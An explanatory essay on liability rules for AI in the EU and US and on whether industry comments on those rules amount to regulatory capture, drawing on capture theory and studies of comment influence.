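# How industry submissions shape liability rules for AI

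## Liability rules and how outside groups comment on them

Liability rules determine who pays when someone suffers damage: the injured person, the company that caused it, an insurer or the state. They also give companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to spend money on preventing them. Most of these rules are older than artificial intelligence (AI), and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have spent years debating whether to adapt them to harm that AI systems cause.

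Public bodies preparing a new rule usually ask outsiders for their views. The replies, called submissions, can be written comments, survey answers, position papers or testimony, and companies and trade associations supply many of the most detailed ones. Some submissions oppose a rule altogether, while others ask to change a liability lever, which is one adjustable part of the rule, such as the standard of fault or the maximum payment. The effect of such a request depends on how the lever affects a victim's chance of getting paid.

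### Fault, strict and product liability

Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that the defendant behaved wrongly and that this caused the damage. In the United States, this usually means proving negligence, which is part of tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements of negligence: a duty, a breach of it, an injury that the law recognises, and causation. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm.

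Under strict liability, even a careful defendant pays for damage from a defined risk or a defective product. European countries apply such rules to cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that the rules are usually justified on the ground that the owner or operator benefits from exposing the public to the risk. The victim need only show that the risk came about, for instance that the car was in the accident.

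Product liability is a strict rule for producers. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Someone hurt in a traffic accident might bring all three kinds of claim, suing the driver for fault, the manufacturer for a defect and the vehicle's owner under a strict rule.

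The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) in September 2022 to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025. The main example in its assessment for the directive was a street-cleaning robot that fails to recognise a colourful pram in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner and hits the pram, injuring the baby. The cause might be an error in the robot's vision software, an update that the supplier never offered or the cleaning company never installed, an inattentive remote supervisor, or an attack on the sensors. A parent who sues for fault has to identify who did something wrong and then show that this caused the injury, when even an expert may be unable to explain how the system works. In a product liability claim against the manufacturer, the parent does not have to identify who was at fault, but such a claim cannot be brought against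 the cleaning company.

### The liability levers

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Normally the victim bears it, but lawmakers can ease it to different degrees. With a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes a fact, such as causation, unless the defendant disproves it, though the victim usually has to establish something else first. With a reversed burden, the victim has less to prove because the defendant must prove that a condition of liability is missing. With an irrebuttable presumption, the defendant cannot disprove the assumed fact. The European Parliament (2020) chose a reversed burden for most AI systems in a model law that it asked the Commission to propose. Operators would be liable unless they could prove that they were not at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every available update.

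Presumptions often work together with disclosure of evidence, the duty to hand over documents and data. The European Union's current text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the new Product Liability Directive (PLD), which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Once a claimant has made the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits of necessity and proportion and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A further presumption applies to claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity and who can show that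 a defect or a causal link is likely. How judges interpret "excessive" may affect large sums of money. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Liability rules cover only certain types of harm, so some victims have no claim under them. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property other than property used only for work, and the loss of private data. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment program because of her ethnicity has suffered none of these harms, so she must rely on national fault-based law or discrimination law. American courts are also often reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses.

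Defences let a defendant avoid liability even after the victim has proved the case. The most important for new technology is the development-risk defence, which lets a producer avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Under the 1985 version of the PLD, only knowledge up to the time the product went on sale counted. The European Union has now extended that period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to send it software updates. A manufacturer that keeps this control also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, if the defect lay in the software or in the lack of a safety update.

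Caps limit how much a liable party must pay. For high-risk AI systems, the European Parliament combined strict liability with a cap of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. The cap applied to each operation of a system, however many people it hurt. If one malfunction injured ten people and each had losses of €1 million, they would share €2 million and receive €200,000 each. Under the new PLD, neither a contract nor national law may limit a producer's liability to an injured person.

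Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that a victim who wins a claim will be paid, but it does not improve the victim's chance of winning. Under the version the European Commission considered for the riskiest AI uses, the victim could claim directly from the operator's insurer, which could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Insurers told the Commission they did not yet have enough accident data to price such policies.

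A liability shield bars or limits claims, often on condition that the firm meets stated duties. Congress has passed many, including one that prohibits certain suits against gun makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of firearms and another that protects volunteers for nonprofit organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) gives the argument that a shield can encourage risky but useful activity, and the opposing argument that it can leave injured people without compensation and weaken a legal deterrent to carelessness. Congress can exclude gross negligence from a shield, limit the shield to some defendants or types of claim, or set up a fund to pay people who lose their right to sue.

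In the US, preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, which is stated in a clause of a statute or regulation, from implied preemption, which courts infer from the structure and purpose of federal law. Congress can add a savings clause to preserve some state law, but such clauses need not favour victims. In its 2020 pandemic relief law, for example, Congress preserved state laws only where they gave volunteer health workers more protection from liability than the federal rule did. The nearest European equivalent is the level of harmonisation. The new PLD mostly forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, whereas the AILD would have let them keep rules more favourable to victims.

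### What a change in proof is worth

Several of these rules can be compared by calculating the expected payment to a victim, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the amount the court can award. Suppose a victim has lost €1 million. The figures are invented and leave out legal costs and settlements.

| Rule | Chance of winning | Maximum award | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, victim proves everything | 20% | €1,000,000 | €200,000 |
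| Fault-based, with a presumption of causation | 50% | €1,000,000 | €500,000 |
| Strict liability | 90% | €1,000,000 | €900,000 |
| Strict liability with a €300,000 cap | 90% | €300,000 | €270,000 |
| Liability shield | 0% | €0 | €0 |

The presumption of causation costs the defendant an extra €300,000 per claim, although it doesn't change the standard of care or the list of compensable harms. For a company that expects a hundred such claims, this one sentence in the rules adds €30 million in costs, which is enough to justify paying a lawyer to write a twenty-page submission about it.

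A rule's name is also a poor guide to what it costs the defendant. Strict liability with the €300,000 cap costs the defendant less than the fault-based rule with a presumption and no cap. The two rules cost the same when the cap is about €556,000 (€500,000 divided by 0.9), and with any lower cap, a company that cares only about its payments should prefer the strict rule. A group that accepts strict liability "with reasonable limits" may therefore be proposing less liability than one that accepts a presumption.

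Legal costs make proof even more important. If the victim must spend €250,000 to bring the case and cannot recover it, she loses €50,000 on average with an ordinary fault-based claim. She will probably not sue, and the company's expected payment falls from €200,000 to nothing. With the presumption, she gains €250,000 on average and has good reason to sue.

When the European debate began, nobody had real data on the odds, so both sides argued from hypothetical accidents. In 2022, the European Commission found no court cases in which the difficulty had come up, because most of the AI systems it was concerned about were not yet on the market.

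### Where outsiders can comment in the United States

Federal agencies write binding rules under powers that Congress gives them, mostly through a procedure called notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating the legal authority for the rule and its terms or subject. It then takes comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through Regulations.gov. It must review the comments and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and the agency's responses to the comments. In most cases, the rule takes effect at least 30 days later.

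The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. The office checks the cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the President's policies. Once the rule is final, people it harms can ask a court to strike it down, for example as arbitrary, which gives the agency a practical reason to answer serious objections. The statute behind this process is short and old. Levin (2025), writing on the duty to respond to comments, points out that Congress has never significantly amended the main provision and that the leading court decisions on it are more than a generation old.

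Agencies can skip the procedure for guidance documents and when they find good cause, such as an emergency. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2012 that agencies that had invoked good cause often still asked for comments after issuing the rule.

Outside groups can also comment before an agency proposes a rule, if the agency publishes a request for information (RFI), a call for public input that need not lead to a binding rule. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a law-school text, includes early feedback of this kind among the extra steps that agencies take voluntarily to lower the risk of lawsuits and delay. A comment at this stage can affect whether the agency proposes anything and how it frames the problem, but its effect is harder to trace because there is no draft rule to compare with the result.

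In a state legislature, by contrast, a committee holds a hearing on a bill, takes written and spoken testimony, and may amend the text. Its members have no general duty to respond to the testimony. Congressional hearings work in much the same way. At a 2007 Senate hearing on preemption, for example, Untereiner (2007) appeared for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, and told the senators that preemption was critically important to business. He described the views as his own and drew on 19 years of representing business defendants and trade associations.

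### Where outsiders can comment in the European Union

EU legislation normally starts with the European Commission, the Union's executive, so the first chance to comment comes before any legal text exists. In a call for evidence, the Commission outlines a problem and invites reactions. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026) reported on one such call, about the lawmaking process, which ran for four weeks in January and February 2026. A public consultation is longer and is usually a questionnaire, to which respondents can attach position papers.

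Consultation answers feed into the impact assessment, in which the European Commission compares policy options, reports the consultation results and justifies its choice. For the AILD, the Commission compared three packages. The first eased the burden of proof. The second added strict liability for especially risky uses, possibly with compulsory insurance, and the third put off that addition until a later review. Most business respondents opposed reversing the burden of proof, which the Commission gave as one of several reasons for proposing rebuttable presumptions instead. It also wrote that the interest of potential defendants in keeping gaps in compensation "should not define public policy". An impact assessment can show a researcher which arguments officials acknowledged, but their stated reasons may not be the ones that decided the matter.

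These stages are changing. According to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, a Commission plan of April 2026 lets officials shorten the standard twelve-week consultation by up to six weeks. In its factsheet on the plan, *A simpler, clearer & better enforced EU rulebook* (2026), the European Commission promises impact assessments for more initiatives and clear requirements for urgent procedures. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that consultation and evidence-gathering could become discretionary. A shorter deadline probably hurts a small victims' group more than a trade association with permanent staff in Brussels.

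After the Commission makes a proposal, the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can both amend it, and they must agree on the same text. For the new PLD, the Council wrote to Parliament with the wording it would accept, which is recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Parliament voted on 12 March 2024. The published text of its position, the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), marks every addition to the Commission's proposal in bold italics and every deletion with a symbol. Readers can see what changed but not who asked for it, because by this stage companies and other groups comment largely through meetings and position papers sent to individual members of Parliament and governments. A directive also needs national laws to carry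 it out, which gives these groups up to 27 more chances to comment.

### Why research on comments fits liability law only in part

Most research on whether comments change rules deals with US federal agencies. Their notice-and-comment process suits this research because it produces a draft, a public file of comments, a final text and an official reply. American liability law mostly comes from the states rather than federal agencies, and judges developed many of its principles case by case.

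The largest modern change in favour of injured consumers came through the courts. They moved quickly to strict liability for defective products in the 1960s, and in 1964 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, endorsed the new standard, according to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*. No agency proposed the change, and no docket of comments exists. Legislatures responded. From the 1980s many states passed laws on product liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) recounts. In 1996 President Clinton vetoed a broad federal bill, and Congress failed to override the veto. An earlier edition of *Products Liability* describes later federal bills as less ambitious, aimed mostly at protecting sellers of particular products or people who commit particular kinds of negligence.

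So a finding that business comments shift agency rules is weak evidence about how a state senator would respond to such comments, since senators have no duty to reply to them and have elections to win. It is even weaker evidence about judges, whom outside groups address through amicus briefs, which are arguments filed in a case by someone other than the parties.

A federal regulation can preempt state liability claims, so a comment on a safety standard is sometimes also a comment on liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation ruled out certain injury claims under state law, even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. In an amicus brief quoted by Adkins and colleagues, the Chamber of Commerce called judge-made law "notoriously ill-suited" to setting nationwide standards. European law also ties liability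 to safety rules. Under the new PLD, breach of a mandatory safety requirement can trigger a presumption of defect, and a producer escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. A company that persuades officials to soften a safety rule for AI may therefore improve its position in later lawsuits, even if it never mentions liability in its comments.

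## What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry has steered a rule or regulator away from the public interest and towards itself. A company that expects to lose money under a proposed liability rule will usually write to the officials drafting it, and the final rule sometimes suits the company better than the draft did. This sequence of events doesn't justify the term, though critics often use it. Anyone may comment, and officials ask for comments because they want to hear good arguments, so the company may have persuaded them with one. Researchers can measure the company's success as preference attainment, which is how closely the final rule matches what a group requested, but the officials might have chosen the same rule if the company had never written.

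Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry, by the industry's own intent and action. One concession in a single bill would hardly qualify. The definition suits liability law because it covers statutes as well as agency rules.

Doole, Stephens and Bertram, writing about environmental regulation, define capture more broadly, as a quest by vested interests for excessive influence over any part of a regulatory system. Under this definition, an attempt can count as capture even if it fails. This helps people spot risks early, but it doesn't help them tell whether a particular rule is worse than it would otherwise have been.

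### The test

Under the stricter definition, anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift

One account of the public interest is that liability rules should minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions and useful products kept off the market. Another is that injured people should receive compensation even if this raises the total. A cap on damages might serve the public interest under only one of these accounts, so a critic has to choose one and defend it. Carpenter and Moss leave the choice open, noting that some people would measure the public interest by welfare economics and others by what democratic majorities repeatedly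 decide.

The draft of a rule is a poor baseline for judging regulatory capture. If legislators delete strict liability from a bill after companies object, the bill has moved towards the companies' position, but the draft may have been too harsh to begin with.

Evidence of motive is also weaker than it looks. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney expected the new Interstate Commerce Commission to adopt the "business and railroad view of things". The letter records only a prediction by an interested observer, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the US airline market until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting the whole test, but even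 there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but consider false diagnoses far more common.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best liability rule for AI would prevent €60 million of harm a year and cost €20 million to comply with and enforce, a net gain of €40 million. After lobbying, legislators pass a weaker rule that prevents €25 million of harm and costs €10 million. The public is €15 million a year better off than with no rule, but €25 million worse off than with the best one. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the weaker rule cost €30 million, the public would be better off with no rule, which is what they call strong capture. Repeal makes sense only for strong capture, and even then it is sometimes better to replace the rule completely.

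They call an industry's success in weakening or removing rules "corrosive capture". They suggest it has become the more common worry in recent decades, and one of their examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Most disputes over AI liability concern weakening of this kind.

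### Why small groups have an advantage

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a large group with a common interest will not automatically pursue it. Each member gets the benefit whether or not she helped to win it, and her own help makes almost no difference. Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made exceptions for small groups, and for groups that can compel their members or reward them individually for joining. A trade association can reward its members by selling them useful services.

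In the earlier example of a hundred claims, a presumption of causation moves €30 million from the company to its future victims. Suppose the victims will come from a million people who use its systems or live near them, and none knows who will be hurt. The presumption gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining €300,000, which is worth €30. For the company, a €50,000 submission pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the presumption becoming law by 0.17 percentage points. For any one of the million, €30 would not justify spending an afternoon on a letter, even if the letter were certain to decide the matter.

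In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist Stigler claimed that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can help with both. Voters who each lose a little have no reason to find out about it. Stigler expected industries to prefer protection from new competitors to cash subsidies, because they would have to share the cash with every newcomer.

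Part of Stigler's evidence came from state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where the average railroad journey was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. Stigler took this as a sign of farm and railroad power. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, repeat a different explanation, that sparsely populated states may have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, in which case the same limits would serve the public. They also note that Congress and regulators removed many barriers to competition in airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, and that governments adopted environmental rules over industry opposition.

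### Information capture

Stigler's theory assumes that politicians respond to rewards. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, which can affect even officials determined to resist industry pressure. A participant gains control over a rule by making the discussion take more time and money to follow than others have.

A US agency must consider all the comments it receives, and court rulings encourage participants to submit too much rather than too little. Companies do not pay for the staff time needed to read their filings. As the file fills with technical detail, groups with little money fall behind and struggle to explain to donors why the details matter, and some drop out halfway through. Agency staff then face a long list of objections from one side, which is also the side most likely to sue, and they are likely to give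 way on at least some points. Appeal courts avoid much of this by limiting the length of briefs.

Wagner began with federal pollution rules, which involve difficult science and huge files. A federal rule on AI could easily produce the same conditions. A state liability bill is less likely to, because legislators can ignore a long comment.

Wagner argues that the process can occur even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their stricter definition requires intent. Whether or not it counts as capture, a one-sided file is a good reason to look for missing evidence, but it doesn't prove that the industry set out to harm the public.

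### The argument applied to AI liability

These theories suggest an argument that industry participation will distort liability rules for AI. It has four premises:

1. Liability imposes large costs on a few AI firms, while future victims are scattered and unknown.
2. The firms therefore take part more in shaping the rules.
3. Their participation changes the rules.
4. The changes leave the public worse off.

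The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 41%. A charge of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would also require proof of intent.

Trial lawyers, insurers and businesses that use AI also have concentrated stakes in liability rules. Trial lawyers who work for a share of the award have an interest in every future case, and they know this before any accident happens. If their share is a third, they can expect €10 million of the €30 million in the example above. Insurers have to pay claims and price policies. A business that uses AI, such as the cleaning company whose robot hits a pram, may have to pay if the developer does not. Stigler's theory allows for such opponents. Veterinarians, whose customers include well-defined groups of livestock farmers, obtained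 licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock. But the interests of these groups only partly match those of victims. A lawyer gains little from a rule that prevents accidents, and a business user may want the developer to pay without caring whether the victim can prove her case.

The claim that firms take part more has better support. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. According to one of the paper's interviewees, AI companies accounted for 77% of high-level European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year. Both figures cover AI policy in general, and liability may have been a small part of it.

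AI firms also disagree with each other. An interviewee in the same study described efforts to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. When firms want opposing rules, a large number of industry submissions need not favour any particular rule. Firms can still agree on some parts of liability law. A developer and a hospital may disagree about who should compensate a misdiagnosed patient, but both would benefit from a cap on what she can claim.

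Statistical studies of comments are the main way to find out whether participation changes rules. Industry can submit a lot and still lose, as Carrigan and Coglianese note of business opposition to costly regulation. It can also get its way because officials already agreed with it.

The hardest premise to establish is that the changes harm the public, because too much liability can also do harm. Suppose a diagnostic program prevents €50 million of harm a year, causes €10 million through its errors, and earns its maker €8 million before any liability. If the maker had to pay for every error, it would withdraw the program unless hospitals agreed to pay more for it. Withdrawal would leave patients a net €40 million a year worse off. Capping the maker's total payments at €500,000 a year could keep the program available, but the maker would then have no financial reason to spend €1 million a year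 on safety measures, even if they would prevent half the errors.

Lawsuits can also go wrong in ways that benefit neither victims nor the public. Wagner cites the settlement over the diet drug combination fen-phen, in which a federal court criticized lawyers for medically unreasonable, assembly-line diagnoses. A company that asks for stricter proof of injury may have such cases in mind, or may be using them as an excuse. Critics therefore have to argue separately, for each change to liability rules that a company seeks, that the change is against the public interest.

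### Three difficult cases

Suppose a firm opposes strict liability for medical AI and shows that small hospitals would stop using a program that saves lives. Officials check the evidence and drop the proposal. The firm saved money, as it intended, but the rule has not moved away from the public interest, so this is persuasion rather than capture. That judgment could change if the firm had withheld records of injuries that pointed the other way, because it would have deliberately led officials to reason from false premises. Even then, one such episode would not be the consistent or repeated misdirection that capture requires.

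Capture is harder to establish when a regulator agreed with industry before receiving any submissions. The submissions cannot have caused her view, although a study of preference attainment would count the outcome as a success for industry. Her view might come from economics or from an election result, and Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation is less likely to be capture when voters approve of it. It might also come from years of contact with the industry. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic theory of unequal stakes with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry convinces regulators to think as it does. Carpenter and Moss accept that this can happen, but they require the same proof as for any other kind of capture, including evidence that firms deliberately shaped the climate of opinion for private gain. A researcher would have to look at earlier meetings,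 jobs and research funding. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, likewise treats capture as harder to diagnose when an agency adopts policies that industry favours than when it fails outright to protect the public.

Large firms sometimes support new duties. If every AI developer had to buy insurance costing €2 million a year, the premium would be 0.02% of sales for a firm with sales of €10 billion and 50% for a start-up with sales of €4 million. Large firms' support for such a rule would be close to what Stigler predicted. The rule could also be a good one, since a start-up's victims need compensation too. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which impose costs that large firms can bear more easily but may still benefit the public on balance.

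The benefit to the large firm therefore doesn't show whether regulatory capture occurred. Better evidence would be whether a risk-based premium, or a public fund for victims of small developers, would protect people equally well, and whether the large firm lobbied against those alternatives. If it did, and the resulting rule was worse than the alternative but better than no rule, it would be reasonable to call this weak capture.

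### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture requires that industry influence led to a policy outcome against the public interest, but it does not require proof of intent. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

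Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them dismissed regulatory barriers to entry as irrelevant when training a model already costs a billion dollars. The interviewees named 14 public interest goals for regulation. Preventing harm was the most common, mentioned in 15 interviews. Others included innovation, privacy and competitiveness, and these goals can require different liability rules.

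The interviewer also showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in 9. Only one expert raised information overload, the tactic closest to Wagner's theory, citing a voluntary risk framework on which many companies had commented.

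These numbers show what a small, hand-picked group considered important at a time when the United States had no general-purpose AI regulations to enforce. The table may have prompted some answers, and the views of company staff are missing. The researchers checked the interviews against press reports and other public material, but they did not measure how much any tactic changed a rule.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), cover more tactics and make a stronger claim. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research to build a list of mechanisms of capture. It then tested and refined the list on 100 news articles, 25 from a private discussion forum and 75 from Reuters coverage around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The final list has 27 mechanisms,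 and the team counted 249 instances of them. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a legitimate way to develop categories, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could get quite different totals.

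Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The experts had collected the forum articles because these concerned regulation and capture, so the difference probably reflects how the articles were selected more than how often companies lobby.

Many of the 249 instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. The list includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing law, neither of which requires any rule to change. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure the extent of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that news reports describe many possible routes to capture. Determining whether any of those routes has changed a liability rule requires comparing submissions with legal texts.

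### Would a central AI regulator make capture worse?

Fear of capture leads some writers to oppose new AI regulation altogether. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology let the largest companies shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rely mainly on general principles that judges apply case by case, including tort law. Wagner's observation, taken from the legal scholar Neil Komesar, that the prospect of damages draws injured people into court gives this approach some support. A victim with a €1 million claim has a much stronger reason to take part than one of a million people who each have €30 at stake.

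Legislatures, however, can change the liability rules that judges have set, and a liability shield for AI developers would itself be a law written for a particular technology. Someone persuaded by Dickinson should be at least as suspicious of the shield as of a new agency.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also opposes a central regulator, for practical and political reasons, but proposes a different replacement. Government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their systems. Developers might choose the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar problem among banks, which can arrange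 their business to fall under the least rigorous regulator.

The possibility that an agency will be captured is a weak reason to reject it without examining what would replace it. A regulator that gives way to industry on some points may still prevent more harm than a private certifier whose income depends on the companies it certifies, or a court that has to apply a liability shield those companies helped write.

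## Whose comments change rules

Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied what officials do with the comments they receive. They agree that businesses send a large share of the comments, but disagree about how much those comments change the rules, partly because they measure change in different ways and at different stages of rulemaking.

### How researchers infer influence

The traditional method is hand-coding, in which a researcher lists the changes that each comment requests, compares the proposed rule with the final one, and records which requests the agency granted. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2018) describes a 2006 study of this kind that covered almost 1,500 comments on 40 rules from four federal agencies. Coders judged how far each rule had changed overall and whether the agency had made the changes that commenters most wanted. Human coders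 can recognise a granted request even when the agency has reworded it, but they are slow and often disagree with each other.

Researchers can measure preference attainment by placing the draft, the final rule and each group's request on one scale, for instance from no liability at 0 to uncapped strict liability at 10. A group has gained if the final rule is closer to its request than the draft was. This method counts partial victories, but it requires deciding how many points a cap on damages is worth compared with a change in the burden of proof.

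Text comparison uses software to find wording that the final rule shares with a comment. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024, working draft) counts the words in phrases of at least ten words that appear in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposed rule. The method can handle hundreds of thousands of comments, but it misses requests that the agency granted in its own words, and it can credit a commenter with a phrase that the agency took from elsewhere.

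Software also has trouble telling a rewording from a real change. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a standard measure of text similarity to classify changes in pollution rules, and it labelled 58 of the most discussed requirements as merely edited. They then read the texts themselves to judge whether a company would have to behave differently under the new version, and classified only 15 requirements as edited. In a liability rule, a one-word change from "may presume" to "must presume" could decide a case.

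Citation tracing uses the explanation that agencies publish with a final rule, which often names particular comments. Kinnard (*Why Comment?*, 2026) traced comments from members of Congress on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. A citation is good evidence that someone at the agency read the comment, but the agency may have cited it only to explain why it disagreed.

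### A draft that moves from 6 to 4

Suppose an agency proposes a liability rule that scores 6 on the scale above. Business groups ask for 2, consumer groups ask for 9, and the final rule scores 4.

The draft was 4 points from business's position and the final rule is 2 points from it, so business gained half of what it asked for. Consumer groups lost 2 points, as their distance from the rule grew from 3 to 5. A study of preference attainment would record a success for business.

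Nobody can observe the influence of business comments, which is the difference between the final rule and the rule the agency would have issued without them.

| Final rule if business had not commented | Actual final rule | Effect of business comments |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 points |
| 5 | 4 | 1 point |
| 4 | 4 | None |

The case in the last row is quite possible. The agency's own economists might have decided that the draft was too expensive, or the White House might have asked for a cheaper rule. The agency might also have wanted 4 all along and proposed 6 to leave room for concessions. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) raises that possibility about pollution rules.

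Consumer groups may also have had influence despite losing ground. If the agency would have lowered the rule to 3 without their comments, they kept it one point higher, at 4. Business groups may have exaggerated their demands. If they asked for 2 in the hope of getting 4, they got everything they wanted.

The comparison can also understate how much business changed the rule. Suppose officials planned a rule at 8 and lowered it to 6 after meeting companies, before publishing a draft. If later comments caused the move from 6 to 4, business shifted the rule by 4 points in total, but a researcher who starts from the published draft will find only 2.

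Researchers try to reduce these problems by studying many rules at once. If rules move towards business more often when businesses send more of the comments, coincidence is a less likely explanation. But companies choose where to comment, and they may write most when a draft is unusually strict or when they expect to win. Yackee warns that nearly all the quantitative research relies on observing such choices, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about causes.

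### Who takes part

Estimates of the business share of comments vary by field. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined rules from four US agencies and found that businesses had sent over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Wagner and colleagues found a larger imbalance in 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Industry supplied on average 81% of the comments and took part in every rule. Public interest groups supplied 4% and took part in fewer than half.

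Businesses also differ widely in how likely they are to comment. Carpenter (2022) released early results from a database of over 260,000 comments on the rules that carried out the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. In the later draft, Carpenter and colleagues matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations and compared these with similar organisations that had not commented. About 12% of commercial banks had commented on at least one rule, but only 2% of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their customers, and 0.2% of other non-profits. The average non-profit that commented had assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for the average one that did not.

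Some of this gap reflects who has a stake, since most charities have no reason to comment on swaps. But wealthier banks were also more likely to comment than other banks, and wealthier listed companies more likely than other listed companies, which is harder to explain by who has a stake.

Rasmussen and Carroll (2014) found that business dominated participation in the European Commission's online consultations too, though the degree varied with the policy.

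### Evidence that business comments work

Golden (1998) examined eleven rules at three US agencies. Businesses sent many of the comments, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the study among early work that found little evidence of disproportionate business influence. Yackee cites Golden's study for the related view that agencies make few, if any, major changes after publishing a proposal. Eleven rules are too few to estimate how often business wins, though they do show that it does not always win.

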